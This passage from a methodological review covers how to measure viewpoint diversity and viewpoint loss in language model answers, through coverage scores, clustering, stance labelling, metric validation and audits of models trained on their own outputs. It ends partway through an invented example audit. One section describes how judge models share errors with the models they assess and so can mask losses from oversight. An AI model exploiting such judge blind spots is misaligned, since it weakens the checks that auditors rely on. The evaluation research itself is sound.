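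A peer reviewer of the paper objected that PluralEval measures whether a viewpoint is present but not how common it is. A view found in a few comments counts as much as a far more popular one, although the Overton window depends on public support. Mundada and colleagues answered that language model researchers generally use "Overton pluralism" in an unweighted sense, with OvertonBench as a notable exception. They added that other experiments in the paper test whether models can tell which opinions received more votes, and they left recovering exact proportions to future work.

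The reply justifies the terminology, but the score counts every viewpoint equally, so it still depends on how the algorithm divides opinions. If the algorithm splits one popular viewpoint into three near-duplicates, omitting that viewpoint lowers the score three times as much as omitting one that wasn't split. In a human evaluation, annotators preferred PluralEval's groups to those of another language-model method 65.5% of the time, but this doesn't show that the groups were free of duplicates.

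Another reviewer asked for evidence that people perceive higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues said this would be hard to test because the judges would need to know every viewpoint in the discussion. OvertonBench avoids this problem by asking each participant only about their own viewpoint.

DebateQA, a 2024 collection of 2,941 debatable questions, pairs each question with several human-annotated partial answers, each presenting one perspective. Its Perspective Diversity score measures how predictable these partial answers are to a small language model that has been given the answer under test. The more predictable they are, the better the score, so the method doesn't need a yes-or-no decision on each viewpoint. It takes little compute, but it doesn't produce a list of missing viewpoints. An answer might also make an opposing argument more predictable just by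 using the same vocabulary, a weakness that also affects embeddings.

### Which viewpoints count as reasonable

Every coverage score depends on who decided what belongs in the reference set. The datasets here use simpler rules than the test of evidence or public support in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. OvertonBench includes every group that emerges from the votes, even one with a single member. WildSCOPE depends on who chose to comment on Reddit, and a reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Fu and colleagues used a list of values that a language model wrote and people reviewed, and they warn that the list may favour the values of majority groups.

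An inclusive rule can reward bad answers. OvertonBench includes questions such as "Are there aliens?" and "What is a conspiracy theory that is likely to be true?" If some participants hold a view with no evidence behind it, a model can raise its coverage by presenting that view sympathetically, and an accurate answer that omits it loses points.

A strict rule for which viewpoints count can hide the losses that an audit is meant to find. Suppose six viewpoints on assisted dying have 61%, 20%, 8%, 5%, 4% and 2% support. If generation 0 expresses all six and generation 5 has lost the two rarest, coverage falls from 1 to 0.67. If the researchers had excluded viewpoints with less than 5% support, coverage would have stayed at 1.

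The boundary also depends on the population. All OvertonBench participants lived in the United States, so a moral view that is common in India but rare among Americans could be missing from the reference set. A model that expressed that view would then gain no coverage and lose validity. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that the set could vary with the group it is meant to represent, which would make this dependence explicit.

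Researchers can't avoid this choice, but they can make it easy to inspect. They can collect viewpoints broadly and then ask a separate panel, which should include people with minority views, which ones are reasonable. They can also publish the excluded viewpoints with the reasons for excluding them, and calculate coverage with and without the disputed ones. If a model's coverage falls over five generations by one calculation but not the other, the disputed viewpoints account for the difference, and readers can judge whether losing them matters. Researchers should finalize the list before anyone reads the models' answers, so that the results can't influence which viewpoints count.

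## Finding viewpoints in text without a list made beforehand

Coverage requires a list of viewpoints to check answers against, and for most questions nobody has made one. Researchers can let the categories emerge from the texts instead. The usual method has five steps:

1. Split each answer into single opinions.
2. Turn each opinion into an embedding.
3. Group embeddings that lie close together into clusters.
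4. Count the clusters, or measure how evenly the opinions fall into them.
5. Compare the result with human answers to the same question.

Mundada and colleagues built their reference set from Reddit threads in a similar way. The method treats each cluster as a viewpoint, which makes sense only if the opinions in a cluster share both a side and a reason.

### Counting reasons with criteria words

An early version used words instead of embeddings. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, proposed "perspective diversity" as distinct from lexical, syntactic and semantic diversity. They gave language models a statement, such as "It's good to be a hard worker", and asked for as many different people's opinions on it as possible. Each opinion needed a stance (agree or disagree), a reason, and a few "criteria", words for what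 the opinion is based on. For example, GPT-4 cited productivity and success when agreeing with the statement, and burnout and stress when disagreeing.

GPT-4 then grouped criteria with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness". The score is the number of groups, counted separately for each stance. Hayati and colleagues also had people write opinions on the same statements, and GPT-4 extracted criteria from those:

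| Statements | Stance | Groups from people | Groups from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms | disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Online debates | agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
| Online debates | disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

The human figures seem to combine several writers, because one person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, while two or more tended to match or exceed it.

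These results are mainly of historical interest. They show how many reasons GPT-4 could list when the prompt asked for both sides, not how many a user would see after asking an ordinary question. The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4 chose the criteria for its own opinions as it wrote them but had to infer the criteria behind the human ones. Counting criteria separately for each stance is still a good idea, so that "respect" counts twice if some people give it as a reason to agree and others as a reason to disagree.

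### Splitting answers into opinions

The choice of unit affects what each cluster represents. Daffara and colleagues distinguish a claim, the smallest unit of argumentation, from an argument, which joins premises to a conclusion. If the unit is a claim, "Sick people would feel pressure to agree" and "The law should stay as it is" are two items, although together they express one viewpoint. If the unit is a whole answer, an answer that covers both sides is one item containing several viewpoints.

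*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) treats each sentence of a book review as one "aspect" of the reviewer's perspective. This is easy to do, but a sentence can contain two opinions or none.

Yao used a language model, DeepSeek v3.2, to extract opinions. Yao instructed it to list every judgment, causal claim or recommendation that someone could dispute, and to leave out plain facts, practical instructions and empty hedges such as "It's complex". Yao, the only human judge, read 398 opinions extracted from 30 responses and accepted 98.2% of them. Claude Sonnet accepted 98.4% of a sample of 1,851. Both figures measure precision, so they don't show how many opinions the extractor missed.

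A second extractor, Kimi K2.5, often produced a different list of viewpoints than the first did from the same response. The average overlap between the two lists was 0.57, where 1 means identical lists. But the two extractors ranked 20 experimental conditions by diversity in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Extraction therefore seems reliable enough for comparing conditions, but less so for deciding whether one rare viewpoint is still present.

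Concessions are a particular problem because an extractor may list an opinion that the answer mentions only to reject. For example, given the sentence "Some people fear that the sick would come under pressure, but safeguards can prevent this," an extractor might list the first half as a separate, opposing viewpoint. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from Kialo debates and Reddit discussions, found that language models tended to misclassify concessions and overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text.

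### Deciding how many clusters there are

Yao's clustering algorithm merged groups of opinions as long as their average cosine similarity was at least 0.65. The table shows how this threshold and the number of opinions affected the count. It compares 20 DeepSeek answers to each question without a persona and 20 answers in which the prompt assigned an occupation, such as elementary school teacher:

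| Average per question | No persona | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions extracted | 328 | 152 |
| Clusters at a threshold of 0.55 | 61 | 72 |
| Clusters at a threshold of 0.65 | 114 | 107 |
| Clusters at a threshold of 0.75 | 183 | 134 |
| Clusters at 0.65, with equal numbers of opinions | 60 | 80 |

The answers without a persona look more diverse under a strict threshold and less diverse under a loose one. With a strict threshold, nearly every opinion becomes its own cluster, so the count mostly reflects how much the model wrote. The bottom row corrects for this with rarefaction, a method from ecology. Yao drew the same number of opinions at random from each condition, counted the clusters, and averaged the counts over 30 draws.

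Even after this correction, the clusters are much narrower than what most readers would call viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built groups from people's votes, with an average of 7 to 10 per question. A cluster count is therefore useful for comparing sets of answers at the same threshold and sample size, but means little on its own.

Majer and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions of embeddings, so that they didn't have to choose the number of sentence clusters. It labels anything outside those regions an outlier, and they excluded the outliers from the analysis. Excluding outliers is reasonable for studying common opinions but risky for studying collapse, because a viewpoint with only a few examples may never form a dense region. If the algorithm discards that viewpoint from the human text, the comparison won't show that the model omitted it. Researchers should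 report how many opinions the algorithm discarded and read a sample of them.

### The effects of prompts and temperature

Yao used this method to find out which changes to a prompt make a model's opinions more diverse. Developers often add detailed personas and multi-agent discussions at the same time, so it is hard to tell which one helps. Yao separated their effects with a factorial design, testing every combination of five levels of persona detail, from none to a 150-word biography, and three ways of collecting answers: single calls, three-turn conversations and group discussions among five agents. Four cheaper changes brought the total to 19 conditions. Yao tested these on 100 questions and seven models, although one model completed only nine conditions.

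The main measure was the mean cosine distance between opinions. Single calls without a persona scored between 0.54 and 0.63, depending on the model, and the changes had these effects:

| Change | Rise in mean distance |
|---|---|
| Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.001 to 0.004 |
| Asking the model to consider diverse perspectives | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Assigning an occupation in one sentence | 0.028 to 0.085 |

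Adding age, race and other demographic details to the occupation did not consistently help, and it lowered the score for some models.

Temperature and the diversity instruction have small effects on mean distance compared with an occupation. But mean distance can barely change when the balance of stances does. In the earlier worked example, going from one stance to an even split raised it by only 0.01. The diversity instruction could therefore have changed the balance of stances considerably and still produced only the small effect Yao measured.

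Giving the model an occupation might also raise the score without adding viewpoints. Answering a question about assertive women in the role of a schoolteacher, the model mentioned girls whose classmates call them bossy. The setting is new, but the point about double standards could also appear in an answer without a persona.

### Covering the parts but not the whole

Counting single opinions also ignores how people combine them. Majer and colleagues tried to measure these combinations by clustering twice. They took 1,000 human reviews of each book, embedded every sentence and clustered the sentences into aspects. They then described each review by the aspects it contained and clustered the reviews into five groups per book, which they call perspectives. They checked which aspects and perspectives appeared in other human reviews and in reviews by five models.

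| Reviews | Aspects covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Other human reviews | not reported | 97.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with personas | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 with personas | 97.9% | 33.8% |

When given personas, Gemini mentioned almost everything human reviewers mentioned, but for most books its reviews still fell into only one or two of the five perspectives.

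The two results are compatible because an aspect counts as covered if it appears in even one sentence of one review. Suppose some people write about assisted dying only in terms of choice, others only in terms of pain, and others only in terms of religious duty. If every model answer includes one sentence on each, the model covers all three aspects, but its answers all have the same mixture and none resembles what any of these people wrote. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user needs, as with long two-sided answers.

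The low perspective scores may have other causes too. Majer and colleagues define a perspective by the proportion of each aspect in a review, but they say their implementation uses counts. With counts, a long review differs from a short one even if both have the same proportions. Human reviews probably vary more in length than a model's do, so some of the five groups might partly reflect length. The choice of five groups also affects the percentages.

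### How much another group of people would cover

A second group of people would miss some of the responses that a first group gave, so a model that misses some is not necessarily narrower than people. To compare the two, Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, split human responses at random into two equal halves and used one as the reference set. They measured how much of the reference set the other half covered and how much an equally large set of model responses covered. A reference response counted as covered if at least one embedding from the set being tested lay within a fixed distance of its own embedding.

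The tasks were to list uses for a rope, name unrelated words and write Harry Potter fan fiction. The held-out human responses covered about 89% of the reference set on each task. Five small open models averaged 35%, 39% and 47% on the three tasks. The models fell furthest short on unusual responses. On the word task, the best model covered 75% as much as people did overall but only 24% as much among the 30% of responses farthest from the center.

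This suggests that models reach common human ideas more easily than rare ones, though none of the tasks involved moral disagreement. Distance from the center of a set of embeddings is also not the same as holding a minority opinion. A held-out human sample would be useful in any study of viewpoints, because it shows how much coverage to expect from people.

### Opposite stances in one cluster

The main objection to these methods is that embeddings often place opposing opinions close together, so a single cluster can contain both sides. In one set of texts from Blair and colleagues, for example, an embedding model placed the original text closer to its reversal than to its paraphrase, so any similarity threshold that grouped the original with its paraphrase would also group it with its reversal.

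Suppose that a clustering algorithm sorts these opinions about assisted dying by topic, so that each row is one cluster:

| Topic | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Dying people have a right to decide. | Dying people have no right to decide. |
| Pain | Some pain is beyond the reach of drugs. | Good care can relieve almost all pain. |
| Pressure | Safeguards can protect sick people from pressure. | Sick people would feel pressure to agree. |
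| Doctors | Doctors should help patients who want to die. | Doctors should never help patients to die. |

If a later version of the model produces only the viewpoints in the "for" column, all four clusters still appear and coverage stays at 100%, even though half the viewpoints are gone.

For example, Majer and colleagues found that one cluster in their data, about lists of must-read books, contained both "Read this book before you die" and a complaint from a reader who could not see why the book was on such lists.

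Yao's results may show the same problem. In an extra experiment, five agents discussed each question, with instructions in the later rounds either to simply continue or to bring out their disagreements. The second instruction raised the number of extracted opinions from 72 to 120 per question, but the mean distance between them fell from 0.723 to 0.716. Yao suggests that the agents wrote rebuttals that stayed on the topics already under discussion. If so, the number of opposing opinions could have increased without raising the mean distance, and stance labels would have shown whether it did.

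Extracting opinions first removes much of the irrelevant variation from the embeddings, such as greetings, anecdotes and stock openings, so differences of opinion should account for more of what remains. However, extraction does not move opposing opinions apart. Yao's extractor was instructed to keep the original wording as far as possible, so opposing claims that shared most of their words before extraction still share them afterward.

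A second reply is that different embedding models give similar results. Yao repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and their rankings of the conditions correlated with the original ranking at 0.88 to 0.96. Yang and colleagues found lower coverage for language models than for people with all three embedding models they tried. This is good evidence that the results don't depend on the quirks of one embedding model, but embedding models can share a weakness, so it isn't evidence that the scores reflect stance. Agreement was also lower for individual questions, at 0.67 to 0.78 in Yao's study, which matters for an audit that reports each question separately.

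The third reply is that researchers have checked the results against human judgment or, in one case, a language model's. Each check tested something different:

| Study | What the judges decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hayati and colleagues | Whether the criteria in a group have similar meanings | 81% of groups did |
| Majer and colleagues | Which of five sentences came from another cluster (judged by GPT-4.1) | 72% to 95% correct, with 20% expected by chance |
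| Yao | Which of two answers contains a broader range of viewpoints | Low agreement between judges (alpha of 0.30) |
| Yang and colleagues | Whether a human response and the model response that covers it are clearly similar | 77% of rope uses, 52% of story themes |

These checks suggest that the opinions clustered or matched together are usually about the same topic, but none measured how often opinions in one cluster take opposite sides. In the test by Majer and colleagues, the odd sentence always came from a different cluster, so opposing sentences within a cluster could at most confuse the judge. Yao's judges compared single answers, while the diversity scores describe whole sets. Yao presents the judges' verdicts as supporting evidence rather than a validation of the metric. A more useful check would be to draw pairs of opinions from the same cluster and ask people whether both support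 the claim.

### Comparing arguments in pairs

A language model can also compare arguments directly, without embeddings. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 195 debates from the *New York Times*, using 1,039 essays by people and thousands by five current models. Gemini 3 Flash extracted each essay's main argument, then labelled each pair of arguments in a debate as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. When Kim and colleagues merged the four labels into two, the model's labels matched those of each of two human annotators on 93 of 100 pairs.

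By this method, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments. The models' figure comes from one representative argument per model, so it shows that different models make the same typical argument, but not how varied a single model's answers are.

Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays that were as different as possible. A typical model then covered 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. This gap, found on contested questions, resembles the one Yang and colleagues found between common and unusual responses.

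Without a second group of human writers for comparison, it is unclear whether 50% to 55% is low. If a new panel of five writers matched the original arguments only as often as the original writers matched one another, it would miss roughly 60% of them. A real panel might miss fewer, because editors probably choose writers who will disagree, which makes matches within a panel unusually rare.

Kim and colleagues labelled stance separately for the 97 debates with two clear sides. By default, 56.1% of the models' essays supported the proposition, compared with 49.7% of the human ones. Asking the models for variety reduced their figure to 49.6%, almost the same as the human one, but individual models still missed about half of the human arguments across all the debates. The stance labels are less certain than the overlap labels, since a human annotator agreed with only 14 of 20 labels on a five-point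 scale.

Pairwise comparison takes far more computation than clustering, because 149 answers with one argument each make 11,026 pairs per question.

### Labelling stance before clustering

A simple way to keep opposing opinions apart is to first use a classifier to label each extracted opinion as supporting or opposing the claim. The algorithm then clusters the two sides separately, so opinions with different labels can't end up in the same cluster, even if their wording is similar. In the assisted dying example, this would give eight clusters instead of four, and losing the "against" column would reduce coverage to 50%.

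If texts are first labelled by stance, the embeddings only have to distinguish reasons within a side, which they do better. Labelling first also reduces the number of pairs to compare, by about half if the texts divide evenly into two sides. Hayati and colleagues counted criteria separately for each stance, but none of the studies that clustered embeddings did the same, so nobody has measured how much this would improve the clustering.

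As with whole answers, labelling errors can make a minority appear where none exists, and clustering could then split it into several false viewpoints. People should therefore read every opinion in the small clusters before counting them as surviving minority views.

An answer can state an opposing opinion only to reject it, so the classifier should record both which side each opinion supports and whether the answer endorses it. Researchers can then count the objections an answer mentions separately from the viewpoints it defends.

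## Testing whether a metric detects viewpoint loss

Before an audit, researchers can test a metric by scoring texts whose stances they know. If removing one side of a debate from the texts doesn't change the score, the metric can't show that a model has lost that side.

### Building sets with a known stance mix

The test starts with a pool of human-written answers to one question, with reliable stance labels and plenty of answers on each side. From this pool, researchers build sets of equal size that differ in one respect at a time:

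| What changes | What stays the same | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| The opposing share falls from 50% to 0 | Variety of wording | Fall |
| The wording becomes more varied | Stances and reasons | Stay level |
| One side loses one of its reasons | Stance shares and variety of wording | Fall for a viewpoint metric, stay level for a stance metric |
| Each answer gains a paragraph of neutral background | Stances and reasons | Stay level |

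Removing one side of a debate usually changes the variety of wording too, because each side tends to have its own vocabulary. Reversed pairs, such as "Dying people have a right to decide" and "Dying people have no right to decide", largely avoid this problem because swapping one for the other changes little besides the stance. However, such pairs are a severe test for embeddings, and real answers rarely match so closely. Alternatively, researchers can draw far more sets than they need and keep a selection in which balanced and one-sided sets have the same range of distinct-2 scores. A metric that still separates them must depend on something other than the variety of word pairs.

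How much a score changes matters as well as the direction. Suppose removing one side lowers a score by 0.01, as in the earlier example with mean embedding distance, and rewording the answers raises it by 0.05. The score falls when a side disappears, but rewording changes it five times as much.

Stance entropy passes these tests by definition if the labels are correct. But if an automatic classifier assigns the labels, rewording a response can change its label, so the tests have to start from the raw text to check the classifier as well as the formula.

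The closest precedent is *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju, 2020), which simulated rankings of 700 documents with known stances and varied how strongly the order favoured some stances over others. All the metrics it tested could distinguish the levels of bias, but which one was most sensitive depended on the number of categories, the mix of documents and the severity of the bias. The simulated documents consisted only of labels, so the study tested the formulas but not the labelling of text.

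### Separating form from content

Tevet and Berant (2020) established the general method in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. They varied one property of a set of texts and calculated its rank correlation with each metric's score. Their tasks were ending a story, replying to a Reddit comment and completing a three-word prompt.

In the "decoding test", language models wrote sets of ten texts at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the "content test", crowd workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then chose one and rephrased it five times. The wording varied in both sets, but the content varied only in the original five. Tevet and Berant also selected a harder collection in which distinct-n could not separate the two kinds of set, by sorting the sets by distinct-n, dividing them into groups of 40, and taking equal numbers of each kind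 from every group.

The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the three tasks:

| Score | Temperature | Content | Content, with wording matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76 to 0.91 | 0.33 to 0.57 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Distance between sentence embeddings | 0.65 to 0.80 | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Human ratings of diversity | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.70 to 0.84 |

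Distinct-n tracked temperature better than human raters did, which suggests that temperature mostly changes the form of a text. For content, the human raters did better than either automatic score. The content test has only two levels, so a score without ties can't have a correlation above about 0.87. The raters reached 0.85 on the story task, which is close to that limit.

Neither test controlled stance. Tevet and Berant suggested a test of sentiment diversity that would control the number of different sentiments in a set of film reviews, but did not run it. A stance test would have the same structure. It might be easier to build than a test of content in general, because Tevet and Berant found it almost impossible to vary content without changing form, whereas a single "no" can reverse a stance.

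*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) used this data to test how well a new metric tracks temperature and human ratings, and also tested the metric on instruction data with added near-duplicates. The main version of the metric finds the shortest set of links that connects all the embeddings, squares the length of each link, and adds up the results, so an exact copy of a text adds nothing to the score. If 100 answers consisted of copies of two texts, one for and one against, a 50/50 split would score the same as a 99/1 split. Real answers are rarely exact copies, but the example shows why a metric that does well on temperature and redundancy also needs a test with a known stance mix.

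### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared 12 metrics on a task in which models write sentences from a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". They reduced the diversity of sets of sentences by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others. They reduced quality by asking for nonsensical sentences or shuffling the words.

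GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set, and a metric's accuracy was the share of pairs in which it preferred the same set as GPT-4o. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, the results were:

| Metric | Good sentences | Nonsensical or shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, up to three words | 73.5% | 27.6% |
| Distinct-4 | 61.7% | 65.9% |
| Mean cosine distance | 72.3% | 80.7% |
| Vendi score on embeddings, order 0.5 | 80.2% | 81.1% |

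Embedding scores were more reliable overall, and self-BLEU usually ranked the wrong set higher when the sentences were bad. But all 12 metrics scored sentences higher on average when their words were shuffled. Any of these scores could therefore rise if a collapsing model began to produce gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues say the task aims for sentences that capture "multiple diverse viewpoints", but they did not vary stance, and a sentence about walking a dog in the park takes no side. Their standard of comparison is also imperfect. On 70 pairs, GPT-4o's preferences matched those of five human annotators 80.6% of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another only moderately.

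Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on the three components of diversity: variety, balance and disparity. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and changed one component at a time:

- For variety, the number of topics rose from 10 to 50.
- For balance, the spread over 50 topics went from even to strongly skewed.
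- For disparity, the 50 topics came from between 10 and 50 broader domains.

They also created artificial embeddings with the same structure. A measure did well if it put the five levels of a component in the right order.

On the artificial data, six measures had average correlations of at least 0.9 with the correct order on every component. None did on real text, where the average correlation for mean pairwise distance fell by about half. Graph Entropy, which scores the structure of a network built from the embeddings, was the best measure overall. It averaged 0.88 on real text, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all, although its results depended heavily on the embedding model.

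The benchmark varied topics, not stances, so a high score on it doesn't show that a measure detects the loss of a stance. When Su and colleagues switched to an embedding model for writing style, the measures could no longer track topic diversity. They would have the same problem with stances if the embedding model placed "for" and "against" close together. The design could still be adapted to viewpoints by replacing domains with stances and topics with reasons. Such a test should also record how much the score changes, because a measure can rank five levels of diversity correctly even when its scores barely differ.

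### How well language models count viewpoints

A language model could count the viewpoints in a text without using embeddings. *PERSPECTRA* tests this ability on texts with known answers. GPT-4o generated the texts by expanding each of 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo into five paragraphs in the style of Reddit comments. The paper compares twelve models with a human baseline on three tasks: counting the different opinions in a mixed text, matching a paragraph to the opinion it came from, and deciding which side most of a mixed text supports.

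The table shows the best model for exact counting, the best for matching and the best for judging the overall side:

| | Exact count | Average counting error | Matched the opinion | Matched at least the side | Judged the overall side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% | 76.4% |
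| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% | 85.6% |

All 12 models miscounted the opinions in 47 of the 500 texts. For these texts, 71.5% of their answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. In one example, eight paragraphs contained only four opinions. Four of the paragraphs made the same point about schools enforcing conformity at the expense of students' mental health. The models seemed to count new wording as new opinions. This is a serious fault in a metric for collapse, since a later generation could lose viewpoints but still get a higher count by rephrasing the rest. The test in the second row of the table would detect this fault.

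People gave the exact count less than half the time, so some of the errors may come from the answer key, which follows how Kialo divides each debate into opinions. For example, Kialo lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions, but a paragraph about hunting fees could easily support both.

The models' errors in judging which side a text took overall had a clearer cause. Of the 34 texts that every model got wrong, 20 conceded a point to one side before arguing for the other. Newer models may do better, but any test of a stance classifier should include texts with concessions.

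### Noise and length

Two samples from the same model rarely get the same score. To measure this noise, researchers can split one sample in half at random, compare the halves as if they came from different models, and repeat this many times. Yao did this with clusters of opinions and found that 29.3% of the clusters in one half had no match in the other. When Yao compared three-turn conversations with group discussions, 79% of the clusters had no match, about 50 percentage points more than between the random halves.

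The halves should be as large as the samples in the main comparison, because smaller samples have fewer clusters in common. To compare 100 answers from each generation, an auditor would collect 200 from generation 0 and split them. If they divide evenly between for and against, the opposing share in the two halves will differ by up to about 14 percentage points in 95% of splits. A fall from 50% to 40% between generations would therefore be within the range expected from chance.

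A noise floor shows whether two samples differ by more than chance, but judging whether either is unusually uniform requires human answers to the same questions. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticise it for lacking a human comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to one prompt share a subject, so they would look similar by that standard even if people had written them. Schaeffer and colleagues do not settle whether models are unusually uniform.

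Scores other than cluster counts can also depend on sample size. *SimAI* (2026), which simulates patients in interviews, used the same 45 patient profiles with between 3 and 25 runs each. One of its diversity scores fell as the number of runs increased, while another, based on average differences between pairs, stayed fairly stable. Sets of answers should therefore be the same size when their diversity is compared.

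The neutral background in the test table directly tests the effect of length. Cutting every answer to the same length is a common alternative, but it can remove the stance, because an answer may begin with a concession and the verdict may come only at the end.

### Raters with differing views

Average agreement with human raters can hide poor performance on one side of a debate. Suppose a judge model's labels match those of 95% of raters who support assisted dying but only 75% of those who oppose it. With equal numbers of each, the average is 85%, which sounds acceptable, but the judge is worse at recognising the position opponents see as their own. Researchers should recruit raters from both sides and report their agreement separately. They should also compare models using only automatic scores, since OvertonBench's high correlation with human ratings largely disappeared under that condition.

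Model judges seem to be weakest where people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, GPT-4o's ratings of answers correlated with human ratings at 0.43 overall, but at only 0.28 for the answers on which human raters disagreed most.

Tevet and Berant found that people rate a varied set of texts as less diverse if the texts are of poor quality, so they asked raters to judge quality first and then ignore it when rating diversity. On moral questions, raters might treat an argument they reject as a poor one. Asking them which viewpoints a set contains is probably safer than asking how diverse it seems.

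### When the judge shares the model's narrowing

Repeating a measurement with a second judge model helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model's answer as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

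effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. By the same formula, two judges are worth only 1.4 votes.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. False contradictions made up 51% of these shared errors. They are a particular problem for diversity scores that count contradictions, because a second judge could confirm disagreements that most people don't see.

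A different type of judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also made nearly all the errors that Jev, a system built to choose between fixed options, had made confidently.

Judges can also share errors with the model they are judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models by accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, so choosing a judge other than the model under test is not enough.

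These studies used questions with correct answers, so applying their findings to moral viewpoints is an inference. If the findings do apply, a judge could hide the loss that an audit is meant to detect. Suppose that generation 0 expresses six viewpoints on assisted dying, but the judge recognises only four and misclassifies the other two as more familiar ones. If generation 5 has lost those two, the judge counts four viewpoints in both generations. A judge's errors often cancel out when generations are compared, but here they don't, because they affect only the viewpoints that disappeared.

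To check whether the judge misses some viewpoints more than others, researchers can add known arguments for each viewpoint to the test sets and record how often the judge finds them. People should write these arguments, because a model that seldom expresses a viewpoint may also write poor examples of it. Researchers should report the results separately for each viewpoint, and do the same with any correction for the judge's errors. If the judge finds 19 of 20 arguments about choice but only 8 of 20 about religious duty, people should search the models' answers for religious arguments themselves.

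## Auditing a model trained on its own outputs

Once researchers have tested their metrics, they can use them to check whether a model loses viewpoints as it trains on its own outputs. They question each generation of the model under identical conditions, so that only the training differs.

### The procedure

1. Before training starts, fix the questions, their wordings, the temperature, the codebook, the list of viewpoints and the exact version of the judge.
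2. Record how the training works: how many answers each generation learns from, the temperature at which the previous generation wrote them, any filtering, any human text in the mix, and whether each round starts from the original model or the latest one.
3. Collect the same number of answers to each question from generation 0 and from every later generation.
4. Train a control on human text, with the same starting model, number of rounds and amount of text, and collect its answers too.
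5. Mix the answers from all the models before labelling them, so that the judges can't tell which model wrote what.
6. Report lexical, semantic, stance and coverage scores side by side for each question.
7. Repeat the training with different random seeds.

Auditors also benefit from keeping every raw answer. If the developer of a commercial judge model updates or withdraws it halfway through the audit, the auditors can relabel all the answers with another judge.

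The control is necessary because further training changes a model whatever text it uses. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* includes one. Its researchers took a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained on human-written biographies, and trained it further either on the same biographies or on ones that the latest version of the model had written. The table shows the results after four further rounds:

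| Measure | Start | Human text | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women in recognising their profession, in points | 13.2 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 42.1% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Perplexity (lower means that the model predicts its training text better) | 16.1 | 12.0 | 11.5 |

The model lost almost as much knowledge when trained on human text as when trained on synthetic text. Without this control, the loss would look like a result of training on synthetic text. Only the gender gap clearly depended on whether a human or a model wrote the biographies.

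In a stance audit, the human text also needs stance labels, and its mix of stances should be about the same as generation 0's. If 40% of the human text opposes a claim that 20% of generation 0's answers oppose, the control will probably move towards opposition, and the comparison will exaggerate the loss in the other model.

Repeating the training matters because one run can be a fluke. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, a superstitiously optimistic persona grew stronger over several generations in one run. When the researchers repeated the later rounds ten times from the same first model, changing only the random seed, the persona never grew in the same way. For sycophancy, 5 of 10 repeats reproduced the growth.

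### An invented audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model answers the question about assisted dying 400 times in each generation, and every answer takes a side. The reference set from the coverage example has two viewpoints in favour and three against.

| Invented score | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Control, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
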